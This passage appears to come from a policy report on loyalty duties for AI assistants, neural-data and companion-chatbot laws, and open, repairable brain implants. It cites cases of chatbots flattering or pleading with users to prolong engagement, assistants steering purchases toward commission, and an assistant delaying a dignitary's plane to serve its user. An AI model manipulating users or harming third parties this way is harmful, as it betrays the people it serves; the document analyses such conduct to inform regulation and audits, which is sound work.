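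Critics object that "best interests" is too vague for a company to follow. Richards and Hartzog answer that courts and regulators can turn a broad duty into specific rules as cases arise, as they have for other fiduciaries. They would also let lawmakers presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company shows otherwise. This would gradually reduce the vagueness, but companies might spend years in court before learning whether, for example, a chatbot's farewell message was lawful.

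In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) set out what a loyal assistant would need. Its designers would remove clear conflicts of interest where they could and prominently disclose any that remained. Users or auditors would be able to find out the system's objectives, and preferably users could adjust them, for example by giving more weight to privacy than to price.

Aguirre and colleagues also propose tying a provider's income to whether people use the assistant at all, through a subscription or the price of a phone, rather than to what the assistant does. A provider whose income depends on which hotel the assistant books has a reason to influence the booking. The change would remove that reason, but, as with any subscription, the provider would still gain from making the assistant hard to leave.

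Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, draws on the law of agency. This law covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as estate agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deploying company gives the model and the user usually doesn't see. If those instructions secretly conflict with the user's, the agent may violate the principle of loyalty. For instance, an agent might follow every instruction its user gave and still be disloyal by searching only the shops its provider had chosen.

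Lange's proposal goes furthest into the training process, and it sorts the measurements a company might use by how far they conflict with the user's interests:

| What the company measures | Lange's assessment |
|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | No conflict, since loyalty requires the company to pursue it |
| Satisfaction | An imperfect guide, so relying on it raises a question of care. It also becomes a question of loyalty if the company knows about a failure and leaves it because fixing it would reduce engagement |
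| Engagement tied to retention or income | A conflict of interest |

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o looks like a failure of care under this classification, because OpenAI had trained it on user approval and withdrew it once the problem became clear. Keeping the model because flattered users stayed longer would have been a failure of loyalty.

Under Lange's strict rule, a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict by preventing it from affecting decisions about users. If that is also impossible, it must stop the activity. To neutralise a conflict, a company could separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, submit training to independent review and record the reasons for its decisions.

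Lange admits that neutralising the conflict may be harder for AI than for financial advice. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can change one without changing the other. With a chatbot, the same replies that help people also make them come back, and companies can't distinguish the two effects with an engagement metric. If they never find a way to separate them, Lange's rule would require them to stop training on the metric, even if that training had made the chatbot more useful.

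A provider can see patterns across many conversations that no user could notice in their own, such as a growing dependence on the chatbot. Under Lange's proposed duty of care, a provider that could look for such patterns and chose not to would also be in breach. But looking for them requires the provider to watch people more closely, which, as Lange points out, increases its power over them.

### An assistant that earns commission

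The practical differences between these rules are easiest to see with an example. A man asks a shopping assistant to choose between two washing machines. After allowing for the price, machine A would be worth £80 to him and machine B £70. The assistant's provider earns a commission of £5 if he buys A and £30 if he buys B. If the assistant's objective gives commission a weight of *w*, the scores are

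$$A = 80 + 5w \qquad\qquad B = 70 + 30w$$

The assistant recommends B when 25*w* is greater than 10, or *w* is above 0.4. At a weight of 0.5, it recommends B, so the man loses £10 of benefit and the provider earns an extra £25.

A *disclosure rule* doesn't change that objective. The assistant still recommends B, but it has to tell him about the £30. This helps if he then asks for a second opinion. But he went to the assistant because he couldn't judge washing machines himself, and knowing the commission doesn't help him work out which one washes better. Aguirre and colleagues expect disclosures either to end up in terms that nobody reads or to become so common that people dismiss them. Benthall and Shekman warn that a system trained to raise clicks on ads can learn to present choices in ways that get uninformed consent. An assistant trained on sales might similarly learn to favour whichever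 wording of the disclosure put off the fewest buyers.

A *no-conflict rule* changes the assistant's objective. The simplest version sets *w* to zero, so the assistant recommends A by 80 to 70. Alternatively, the provider could negotiate the same £15 commission on every machine. The scores would then be 80 + 15*w* and 70 + 15*w*, and the assistant would still recommend A whatever the value of *w*.

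An equal commission still favours buying something over buying nothing. Suppose the man could have his old machine repaired, which would be worth £90 to him and pay the provider nothing. The assistant would recommend A over the repair if 80 + 15*w* were more than 90, or *w* were above about 0.67. To remove this conflict as well, the provider would have to ignore commissions completely or earn its money another way.

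A *best-interest rule* requires more than the absence of a conflict. An assistant with no interest in commission might still compare only the two machines the man mentioned and recommend A. An assistant that had to serve his best interests would ask what was wrong with the old machine and suggest the repair. It would also need a good estimate of what each option was worth to him, and commission could still distort that estimate. If the provider estimated benefit from what earlier customers bought, and an older version of the assistant had pushed them toward B, B would look popular and its estimated benefit might rise from £70 to £95. The new assistant would then recommend B over both A and the £90 repair, even with *w* at zero.

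### How an auditor could check

An auditor could apply the test for an owner's influence to this purchase by swapping the commissions and keeping everything else the same. With *w* at 0.5, the assistant originally recommends B by 85 to 82.5. After the swap, A pays £30 and B pays £5, so the assistant recommends A by 95 to 72.5. The man's needs and the machines haven't changed, so the commission must have decided the original recommendation.

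One swap can miss a smaller bias. With *w* at 0.3, the assistant recommends A both times, by 81.5 to 79 before the swap and by 89 to 71.5 after it. The auditor could detect smaller biases by using products that are almost equally good. If A were worth only £2 more than B, the swap would change the recommendation for any weight above 0.08. A language model may also give different answers to the same question, so the auditor would need to repeat each test many times.

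Swapping commissions detects bias only if the assistant uses the commissions when it makes a recommendation. If the provider had instead kept whichever version of the assistant earned the most, a bias toward B's manufacturer would remain after the swap, and the auditor would wrongly clear the assistant.

To catch this, the auditor would have to examine how the provider chose the version. Lange's audit trails would record the reasons for such decisions in a form that outsiders could review. The auditor could also ask the provider to compare the version with one trained without the commercial objective, as suggested earlier. That would be expensive for a large model, but the provider could run the comparison on a smaller one or only on the last stage of training.

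Benthall and Shekman offer a broader checklist for audits. An auditor would ask what setting the system works in, whom it serves, how its designers assess each person's interests, how they combine them, whether the system is loyal to those interests, and whether its designers took enough care. The order matters because an auditor has to decide what counts as good for the man before testing whether the assistant is loyal to him.

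### Who decides what is good for the user

The washing-machine example assumes somebody knows what each option is worth to the man. But he may care about things the assistant doesn't measure, such as a machine's colour or the politics of its manufacturer.

Richards and Hartzog describe two forms of loyalty that the law already uses. Under the obedience form, the fiduciary follows instructions, so a lawyer must usually accept a client's decision even when it looks like a mistake. Under the best-interests form, the fiduciary can overrule the person, so the trustee of a teenage orphan's money can spend it on education even if the teenager wants a sports car. Richards and Hartzog prefer the best-interests form for digital services because companies know much more than their users and few people have time to manage every setting.

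The comparison with an orphan also shows why such a duty could become paternalistic. Most users of an AI assistant are adults, and many would object to a company deciding that they shouldn't have a sports car. Oddly, a law passed to limit the company's power over people would also require it to form views about how they should live.

Standard definitions of a person's interest don't solve the problem. Benthall and Shekman give the example of the prudent investor rule, under which trustees generally have to invest according to modern financial theory. This makes a trustee's job clearer and easier to check, but a beneficiary who wants to avoid certain companies for political reasons may have no right to insist on it. They also imagine a similar "prudent user rule", based on research into addiction and wellbeing, under which a court could find a social media company negligent for treating engagement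 as proof that users were benefiting. The rule would be useful against that weak excuse, but more worrying as a complete account of how a sensible person uses a chatbot.

The question becomes harder when people want different things at different times. Benthall and Shekman cite an argument that a data fiduciary may have a duty to correct for people's impatience, as a financial adviser might encourage a client to save. Suppose the woman who wanted more sleep is still talking to her assistant at midnight. A rule that the assistant obey her would let her continue, while a strict best-interest rule might require it to end the conversation. Ending it would follow her own considered instruction if she had asked the assistant that morning to stop at eleven. Without such a request, the assistant would be imposing someone else's judgment of what is good for her.

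One way to limit paternalism is to use loyalty mainly as a restriction on the provider. The provider couldn't let its own interests affect how the assistant treats a user, but she would decide what the assistant should help her do. The assistant could tell her it was midnight, for example, but would need her permission to do more. She would be free to make bad decisions, as a lawyer's client is. A best-interest rule could still give stronger protection to people who can't easily protect themselves, such as children or people in a mental health crisis.

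Under this compromise, a companion app could still make someone more attached to it and then grant their request for longer conversations. To close that gap, the restriction on the provider would have to cover both fostering the attachment and granting the request.

The stakes are higher with brain interfaces because a provider could change what a user wants. A user might ask an implant to dull a craving for sugar, and a loyal provider could help. But a provider that had to pursue the user's best interests without being asked might conclude that it should dull the craving anyway, which few people would accept from their doctor. Lange would require stronger justification when a developer changes a system mainly because of its own view of users' welfare, and would have the developer offer alternative settings where possible. He would also require advance notice of important changes, a reasonable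 transition period and, where the technology allows, a copy of the user's history that they could take elsewhere. These measures would make it easier for users to leave a provider if they came to dislike its idea of a good life.

Loyalty to one person can also harm others. Aguirre and colleagues retell an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a man accidentally schedules dinner with a visiting secretary-general on the same evening as his anniversary dinner with his wife. His devoted assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues think a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's manners and concern for other people, within firm ethical limits. They accept that this does little about users who lack such concern, so a duty of loyalty has to be combined with laws that protect everybody else.

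### Laws that forbid particular conduct

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these questions by regulating specific kinds of data or behaviour. Data rules limit what a company may collect, keep or share, and design rules limit how its product may treat people. A rule on objectives would limit what the company may train the system to achieve.

| Rule | Status | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Has applied since February 2025 | Design, judged partly by its purpose and effects |
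| Colorado's neural-data law | In force since August 2024 | Data |
| California's neural-data law | In force since January 2025 | Data |
| Montana's neural-data law | In force since October 2025 | Data |
| Connecticut's neural-data law | In force since July 2026 | Data |
| US federal MIND Act | A bill, introduced in September 2025 | Data, beginning with a study |
| Chile's constitutional protection of brain activity | In force since 2021 | Data, and potentially design |
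| UNESCO's neurotechnology recommendation | Adopted in November 2025, not binding | Data and design |
| New York's companion-chatbot law | In force since November 2025 | Design |
| California's companion-chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Design |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the objective. It forbids AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

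The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. A company therefore couldn't escape it by showing that nobody had instructed the system to manipulate anyone. This matters because the steering algorithm in the cursor game needed no such instruction. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that help courts interpret it, warns that machine-brain interfaces give more control over the stimuli that reach a person. The same recital protects lawful medical treatment and says that ordinary lawful advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself.

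The requirement of significant harm leaves out many of the cases this objection to merging is about. The most effective farewell message in De Freitas's experiment kept people for about 80 extra seconds. A decoder that chose the wrong coffee shop would leave its user with a slightly worse coffee. Regulators might be able to add up many small harms, but they would first need to detect them and trace them to the system. A fiduciary duty would be easier to apply in such cases because it would forbid the conflict of interest even if nobody could measure the harm.

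Calls to protect neural data came well before most of the laws. *Developing Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI* (Cussins, 2017) describes a group of 27 neuroscientists, ethicists and engineers who wanted companies to collect neural data only from people who had opted in. The group also wanted international treaties to protect people's mental integrity and their ability to choose their own actions.

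The state laws in the table deal mainly with the first demand. Colorado and Connecticut added neural data to the sensitive information that companies need consent to process. California gives people a right to limit how companies use their neural data. Montana extended its genetic privacy law to data from neurotechnology.

Small differences in how states define neural data could affect what their laws cover. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so a company that used brain recordings only to predict what someone wanted might fall outside it. Connecticut's law covers measurements of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). Colorado and California also include the peripheral nerves, so their laws could apply to a wristband that reads nerve signals to the hand.

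None of these four laws regulates what a company may train a decoder to achieve. A company could get valid consent for every recording, store the recordings securely and still adjust the decoder's prior to favour a coffee chain that pays commission. Restrictions on data can make such influence harder by limiting what the company knows, but the cursor game showed that a machine can steer someone without much information about them.

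The MIND Act, a US bill, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to study neural data and recommend how to regulate it. The study could lead to stronger rules, but the bill itself would impose few obligations on companies. UNESCO's recommendation is broader. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-medical use of neurotechnology by children, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. However, governments can ignore the recommendation because it isn't a treaty.

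Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that recorded his brain's electrical activity. He complained that the company kept his data for research and that he couldn't get full access to it without paying for a licence. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

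The ruling shows that a person can enforce rights over brain data against a foreign company. It doesn't address manipulation, because Girardi's complaint concerned the data Emotiv had kept, not what the headset had done to him. The constitution's wording about protecting brain activity might one day support a case about harmful stimulation.

**Companion chatbots.** New York requires companion apps to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The apps must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. California has similar requirements for suicidal thoughts. When the provider knows that a user is a minor, California also requires the app to suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

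These laws may help in the worst situations, but a reminder every three hours wouldn't affect a chatbot that, after 15 minutes, pleads with someone to stay. An earlier draft of California's law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging people to use the app more or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, like those that kept players choosing the target square in Dezfouli's experiment. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

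Penalties vary widely. Companies that break the EU's ban on manipulation can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from companion-app companies. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. This right to sue could be valuable because it doesn't depend on a regulator having the time or political support to act, but the user would still have to discover the violation.

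Older laws can also apply to these products. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million after finding that it had processed users' data without a proper legal basis and had failed to check their ages adequately. The authority had also worried from the start about Replika's effect on users' emotions, but it did not base the fine on that concern.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest using existing US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. An assistant that claimed to work for its user while secretly favouring the company could count as deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require companies to disclose information about such conflicts. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement.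 The orders began a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Regulators need this information to connect a chatbot's behaviour to the company's business model, and users can't compel companies to disclose it.

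## Open hardware and control of the device

A user who owns an AI model still has to reach it through a device that somebody else may control. Advocates of open hardware want manufacturers to publish a device's design, firmware (the code that runs its chips) and interfaces so that people can examine and change them. They argue that a person keeps control of a merged AI layer only if that person, or somebody they trust, can inspect the device between brain and model, repair it and connect it to another provider.

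### What a closed device lets its manufacturer do

*Overcoming failure* (Dalrymple et al., 2025) lists the main hardware of an implanted neural interface: a pulse generator or recorder, power and communication parts, packaging, wires and electrodes. Several layers of software run on this hardware, and each gives the manufacturer a different kind of power.

| Layer | What a closed design allows | What openness would make harder |
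|---|---|---|
| Electrodes and chips | Using parts and connectors that no rival can supply | Stranding users when a part runs out |
| Firmware | Recording or sending more than the user knows about | Hidden recording and secret ways in |
| Decoder | Favouring some commands when the signal is ambiguous | Biases that nobody outside can find |
| Stimulation limits | Changing the permitted range without explaining why | Stimulation that the patient and doctor don't know about |
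| Update keys | Replacing any of the software above | Changes the user hasn't accepted |
| Connection to outside software | Sending every request to the company's own assistant | Being tied to one AI provider |

If the biased decoder that ordered the man's coffee from a chain were open, an auditor could replay the recording of his brain signals with different priors and see whether the order changed. Reading the code might not reveal the bias, which in a neural network could be spread over millions of weights. The auditor would therefore need the raw recording as well as the decoder.

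The update keys matter most because whoever holds them controls the other software. A manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the device installs only software that carries a valid signature. This keeps intruders out, which is essential in a device that stimulates the brain. But it also means a user can have the complete source code and still be unable to run an altered version. TiVo's video recorders worked this way in the 2000s. They used open-source software but would not run it if the customer had changed it.

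The connection to outside software is probably the safest layer to open, because a user who sends decoded text to a different chatbot doesn't alter the electrodes or the stimulation. This layer also matters most to the commercial objection, because it determines whose AI model the person is coupled to. A manufacturer could publish the format of the decoder's output and let the user choose where to send it, while keeping tight control over everything that could cause an injury.

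### Buterin's case for open brain interfaces

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, supports merging for much the same reason as Musk. In a 2023 essay, he argued that someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to stop every small group with a few computers. People working with their hands couldn't keep up with such a system. He proposes brain interfaces as a first step toward closer cooperation, because they could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds and make it easier to ask a computer for help.

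Unlike Musk, Buterin treats ownership of the interface as a danger in itself. Blockchain.News' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for Open Source Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) reports his warning that a proprietary interface with a backdoor, a hidden way in, could lead to literal mind reading. In a 2025 essay, he argued for openness at every level of important technology, from chips to applications. He also wanted people to be able to verify that a device matches its published design. A closed system gives its maker, and anyone who breaks into it, power that users can't detect.

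His warning is about future devices. Participants at a July 2026 panel, summarised in the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Understanding the BCI Stack* (2026), agreed that today's interfaces can't literally read minds. But they thought companies could combine neural data with machine learning to predict and manipulate behaviour, and they expected this risk to grow as the devices improved.

Buterin's argument is stronger against spying than against a company that trains an AI layer for profit. Such a company can change the AI's objective through regular updates or a hosted assistant, so it doesn't need to hide anything in the device.

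### What open devices can do now

The best-known open project is OpenBCI, an American company that sells equipment for recording brain activity through the scalp. Its software is free on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the hardware costs money, according to downes.ca. Its Cyton board records eight channels 250 times a second, and an add-on board increases the number of channels to 16.

Neuralink's implant, by comparison, samples each of its 1,024 electrodes thousands of times a second. The position of the electrodes matters even more than their number. An electrode in the cortex can pick up the electrical spikes of individual neurons, whereas one on the scalp records the activity of millions, blurred by the skull. Scalp recordings can show, for example, whether someone is asleep or which of several flickering symbols they are looking at, but they can't capture movement signals in as much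 detail as an implant.

For some tasks, the speed difference is smaller than this suggests. In 2015, Chen and colleagues reported a scalp system that let people spell at up to 5.3 bits per second by looking at flickering letters. Neuralink's claimed record is 11.32 bits per second, about twice as fast, although the two figures come from different tasks. Chen's system used laboratory equipment and would be useless to someone who can't control their gaze.

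OpenBCI's users include researchers, students and hobbyists. Zoe Steine-Hanson of OpenBCI and Christoph Guger of g.tec, a company that makes brain-recording equipment, told the panel that open components had supported medical research and workshops involving thousands of people. But they didn't want every layer open. They said some firmware stays closed for safety, partly because of rules on electromagnetic interference.

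So the open devices that people can buy today are mostly ones they can take off, and they record the brain without stimulating it. A closed design would do the most harm in an implant, where open alternatives are scarcest. One exception may come from Hunter Peckham, an engineer at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio who has long worked on implants that restore movement. *Abandoned* (Drew, 2022) reports that Peckham plans to publish the designs and supporting documents for his team's new implants so that others can copy and adapt them.

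### People left with unsupported implants

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, a retinal implant for people blinded by an inherited disease. *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) describes how a camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a small processor, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 points. The glasses transmitted the pattern to the implant, which stimulated the eye. Users saw patches of light and dark, which let one user, Terry Byland, stay within the painted lines of a crossing.

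In 2013, the Argus II became the first artificial-vision device approved by US regulators, according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*. More than 350 people received one. In July 2019, its maker, Second Sight, told them it was ending production but would keep supporting them for years. The following March, the company ran out of money. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports that the company laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees and that upgrades stopped.

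The company didn't tell its users about the layoffs. Ross Doerr, who had been expecting a software upgrade, found out when he rang his therapist. He then struggled to get a dental X-ray because his dentist didn't know whether it was safe. When a doctor wanted to check him for a possible brain tumour, Doerr couldn't find out whether he could have an MRI scan.

Openness could have solved some of these problems. Another firm could have made the glasses and processors from published designs, and programmers could have continued the upgrades. Published safety data might have answered the dentist's question. But nobody can repair an Argus II inside the eye. Published designs would have helped little when Barbara Campbell's implant stopped working in a New York subway station in 2013. Second Sight was still in business then, and the implant never worked again.

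Closed software did more obvious damage when Autonomic Technologies (ATI) collapsed in 2019. More than 700 people had the company's implant for cluster headaches, an extremely painful condition. Drew reports that users and their doctors lost access to the software they needed to recalibrate it. The implants could still work, so doctors could have kept adjusting them if the software had been published. Uni Nova, the University of Basel's magazine, calls such cases "neuroabandonment".

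Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer and one of ATI's users, mended the charging port on his remote control and replaced its battery several times, eventually ordering a custom-made one from China. His insurers first warned him not to tamper with the device, then agreed to pay for parts. Another user, Timothy White, had medical training and found that a migraine drug suppressed his headaches, but only at triple the recommended dose. Most patients don't have this kind of expertise, and even Möllmann-Bohle knew there were faults he couldn't fix.

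Another company's product can sometimes replace an abandoned implant. At least 3,000 people had received Nuvectra's spinal stimulators when the company filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and they could switch to similar devices. But the surgery and new device cost about $40,000, and recovery took weeks. Standard connectors could reduce the need for such operations by letting a new stimulator work with existing wires. Pacemaker manufacturers agreed on some standard parts in the early 1990s. In a 2021 survey, 86% of surgeons who implant neurostimulators wanted standard connectors for those devices.

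These failures affected more than 4,000 people and show how much users can lose when they stop using an implant. The loss can even exceed the benefit the implant originally gave, because stopping stimulation can bring symptoms back worse than before, as Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access*. The failures aren't evidence, however, of companies steering users toward a commercial goal.

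People who rely on a removable device can also lose support when its maker fails. A 2020 editorial in Neurotech Reports describes the failures of ATI and eNeura. Both companies had treatments that worked for many of their customers. eNeura's was a migraine device that users held against their heads.

Even when the designs are available, somebody has to pay for maintenance. Jennifer French, who is paralysed, has been using an experimental implant from Case Western since 1999 to help her stand. It has failed four times, and each time the university's team has provided the surgery and parts. The same team uses old components and research grants to support people with a related hand implant, whose manufacturer closed in 2001. French told Drew that she lives every day with the possibility of losing the technology.

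Most trial participants have less support. Foulkes and colleagues write that participants almost always lose access to maintenance when a trial ends, and that insurers often refuse to pay because the device is experimental. US courts have so far recognised no general right to continued care. In a 2010 trial, Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an implant that warned her of seizures. AusDoc's *What happens when medical device companies ‘abandon’ patients with experimental brain implants?* says the implant changed her life. The company behind the trial ran out of money, and surgeons removed the device although she wanted to keep it.

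### Karen Sandler and the right to inspect

Karen Sandler, a lawyer who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, has a heart condition that can cause sudden death. Her doctors recommended an implanted defibrillator, which delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. She asked manufacturers to let her read its source code and offered to keep it confidential. They refused, and she eventually accepted the implant without seeing the code.

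When Sandler was pregnant, her defibrillator misread harmless palpitations as a dangerous rhythm and shocked her. Her doctors gave her drugs to slow her heart until the pregnancy was over. She points out that few people with defibrillators are pregnant, so manufacturers have little commercial reason to design for them. With access to the code, she could have looked for someone to fix the problem, even if she couldn't fix it herself.

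The law has since given patients some access. US copyright law generally forbids breaking digital locks on software, but the government grants exemptions every three years. One exemption, requested by Sandler and others, has let patients get data from their own implants since 2015. Another has covered the repair of medical devices since 2021. Neither exemption requires manufacturers to help, and the law still restricts the supply of tools for breaking locks, so the exemptions are most useful to people who can do the work themselves.

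Ordinary repair laws offer little to people with implants. New York and Minnesota require manufacturers of many electronic products to supply parts and manuals, but both states exclude medical devices. A New Yorker therefore has a stronger legal right to get a phone repaired than an implant's remote control. Colorado has a repair law for powered wheelchairs, which suggests that lawmakers could write rules for other equipment that disabled people depend on.

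The European Union's Data Act goes further on interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together. Since September 2025, users of connected products have had a right to the data those products generate, and they can have it sent to another company. This could help that company calibrate its own decoder for them. But the right doesn't cover the original decoder, or everything its maker infers from the data.

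A right to data is also less useful if only one company can read the format. The Open Knowledge Foundation panel cited fitness trackers as a warning, because their makers often use closed formats and don't give people the raw measurements. Harry Halpin of Nym Technologies, a privacy company, told the panel that open standards were crucial. He also mentioned Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent websites a request not to track the user. Most websites ignored the request, so a standard for brain interfaces would need some way to make companies comply.

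### Checking the chip

A published design shows what a chip is supposed to do, but a factory could make something different. Software is easier to check because an auditor can compile the published code and compare the result, bit by bit, with what the manufacturer distributes. To check a chip, the auditor has to examine it physically, and the most thorough methods destroy it.

Auditors could instead test random chips from the factory. If the manufacturer had altered 1% of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip in a sample of *n* would be

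$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If 1% of implants have been altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is therefore a good safeguard against large-scale tampering. But if someone altered a single implant out of 30,000, the same sample would have only a 1% chance of including it. The patient also can't have their own implant taken out for inspection.

Less destructive methods may help. Silicon lets some infrared light through, and the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has used this to photograph the internal layout of suitably packaged chips without destroying them. Such images can reveal large changes to a circuit but may not show small ones. They would be most useful for checking an implant before surgery, or for a headband that somebody could take to an inspector every year.

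Answering the objection to merging may not require perfect verification of the hardware. A company that wanted to change millions of users' behaviour would find it much easier to alter a model or an update than to hide extra circuits in every chip. Opening the software and controlling the updates would therefore protect most users more than inspecting the chips.

### When users change the stimulation

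Open stimulation software carries a risk that open recording software doesn't, because a mistake could injure someone. Engineers assess one danger, damage to tissue, by calculating how much charge each pulse delivers per unit of electrode surface:

$$\text{charge density} = \frac{\text{current} \times \text{pulse length}}{\text{electrode area}}$$

A pulse of 3 milliamps that lasts 60 microseconds delivers 0.18 microcoulombs of charge. A typical deep-brain electrode has an area of about 0.06 square centimetres, so the charge density is 3 microcoulombs per square centimetre, well below the usual limit of 30. A manufacturer could build that limit into the hardware so that no software, whoever wrote it, could exceed it.

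Such a limit would still allow other harm. In this example the current could rise tenfold before reaching it, and a patient might have mood changes or lose control of their movements long before that. A doctor could set a much tighter range for each patient. But a company might still be able to reward someone for using its product with stimulation in a medically safe range, so safety limits can't replace control over when and why the stimulation happens.

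People with diabetes have shown that users can sometimes modify medical devices safely. Some wrote software that read a glucose sensor and adjusted an insulin pump, at first by exploiting a security flaw in older pumps. Burnside and colleagues tested a version of this open-source system in a randomised trial of 97 people, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. Those who used it spent about 14 percentage points more of their time in the target glucose range than the comparison group, and nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

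This is encouraging, but insulin dosing is easier to check than brain stimulation. Doctors and patients broadly agree on a healthy range for glucose, and a sensor can measure glucose levels every few minutes, but no sensor can measure whether a change in someone's mood or wants is good for them. A person whose stimulation had altered their judgement might also choose the next adjustment badly.

Certification is another difficulty, because regulators approve a particular design. A clinic might refuse to support a modified implant, and an insurer might refuse to pay for it. Users would still depend on surgeons and on a factory that makes sterile parts. In practice, openness might mean that patients can choose among several approved suppliers and clinics, while very few modify their implants themselves.

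### An open device with a closed model

Suppose a woman buys a headband with published circuits, open firmware and an adjustable decoder, then connects it to a commercial assistant that its provider has trained to lengthen conversations. The headband works as its designers promised, but the provider still sets the assistant's objective.

Open hardware makes it easier for her to change assistants, because she can keep the same headband. This helps her much less if all the good assistants have similar objectives, or if she enjoys talking to her current one too much to look for another.

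Someone with a carefully trained local model also gains little from it if a closed decoder changes their requests before they reach the model, or if the headband won't connect to it. Open hardware and user-owned models therefore protect people best when used together.

### Escrow, audits and shared keys

Manufacturers have reason to resist full openness, because they want to recover the cost of research and worry about liability for other people's changes. With code escrow, a company gives its source code, designs and signing keys to an independent trustee, who releases them if the company fails. In ATI's case, this could have let another organisation maintain the programming software.

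The trustee would also need money to pay engineers. Drew lists several proposals for funding support after a bankruptcy, including cash in escrow, compulsory insurance and priority for users over other creditors. Robert Levy, a neurosurgeon in Florida, now refuses to implant a new company's product unless the company guarantees in writing to support his patients if it fails. That gives the company a reason to plan ahead, but the guarantee may be worthless if the company goes bankrupt without having set the money aside. Peter Donato, then the interim head of the company that had bought ATI's patents, doubted that manufacturers would pay for a safety net unless governments forced them to.

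Independent audits could protect people while the company is still operating. Auditors could read confidential code, replay recordings through the decoder and check that the software on sale matches the version they examined. *New England Neurosurgeons Champion Human Fidelity for Brain Device Industry* (Cavuoto, 2026) describes a related proposal for a standard that measures how well brain implants meet the needs of the people who use, support and pay for them. A good score would help a patient choose an implant, but auditors would have to repeat their checks after every significant update for the audit to remain reliable.

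The patient, the manufacturer and an independent medical trustee could also each hold an update key, with the device installing an update only if two of them sign it. Ordinarily the patient and the manufacturer would approve updates together. If the manufacturer went bankrupt, the patient and the trustee could approve a repair by another firm. If the patient were unconscious, the manufacturer and the trustee could fix an urgent fault. The manufacturer could no longer change the device's objective alone, and a patient couldn't remove a safety limit in a bad moment without a second signature.

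This arrangement would work only if the trustee were independent and patients understood what they were approving. A patient who needs an update to keep speaking may accept whatever comes with it, including a new default assistant. Manufacturers could reduce that pressure by separating medical fixes from commercial changes, so that patients could refuse the commercial changes and still get the fixes.

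If an escrow contract lets the trustee release the code only after a bankruptcy, it doesn't help users when a profitable company ends support for older implants or starts sending every request to its own chatbot. The contract could list those events as grounds for release too.
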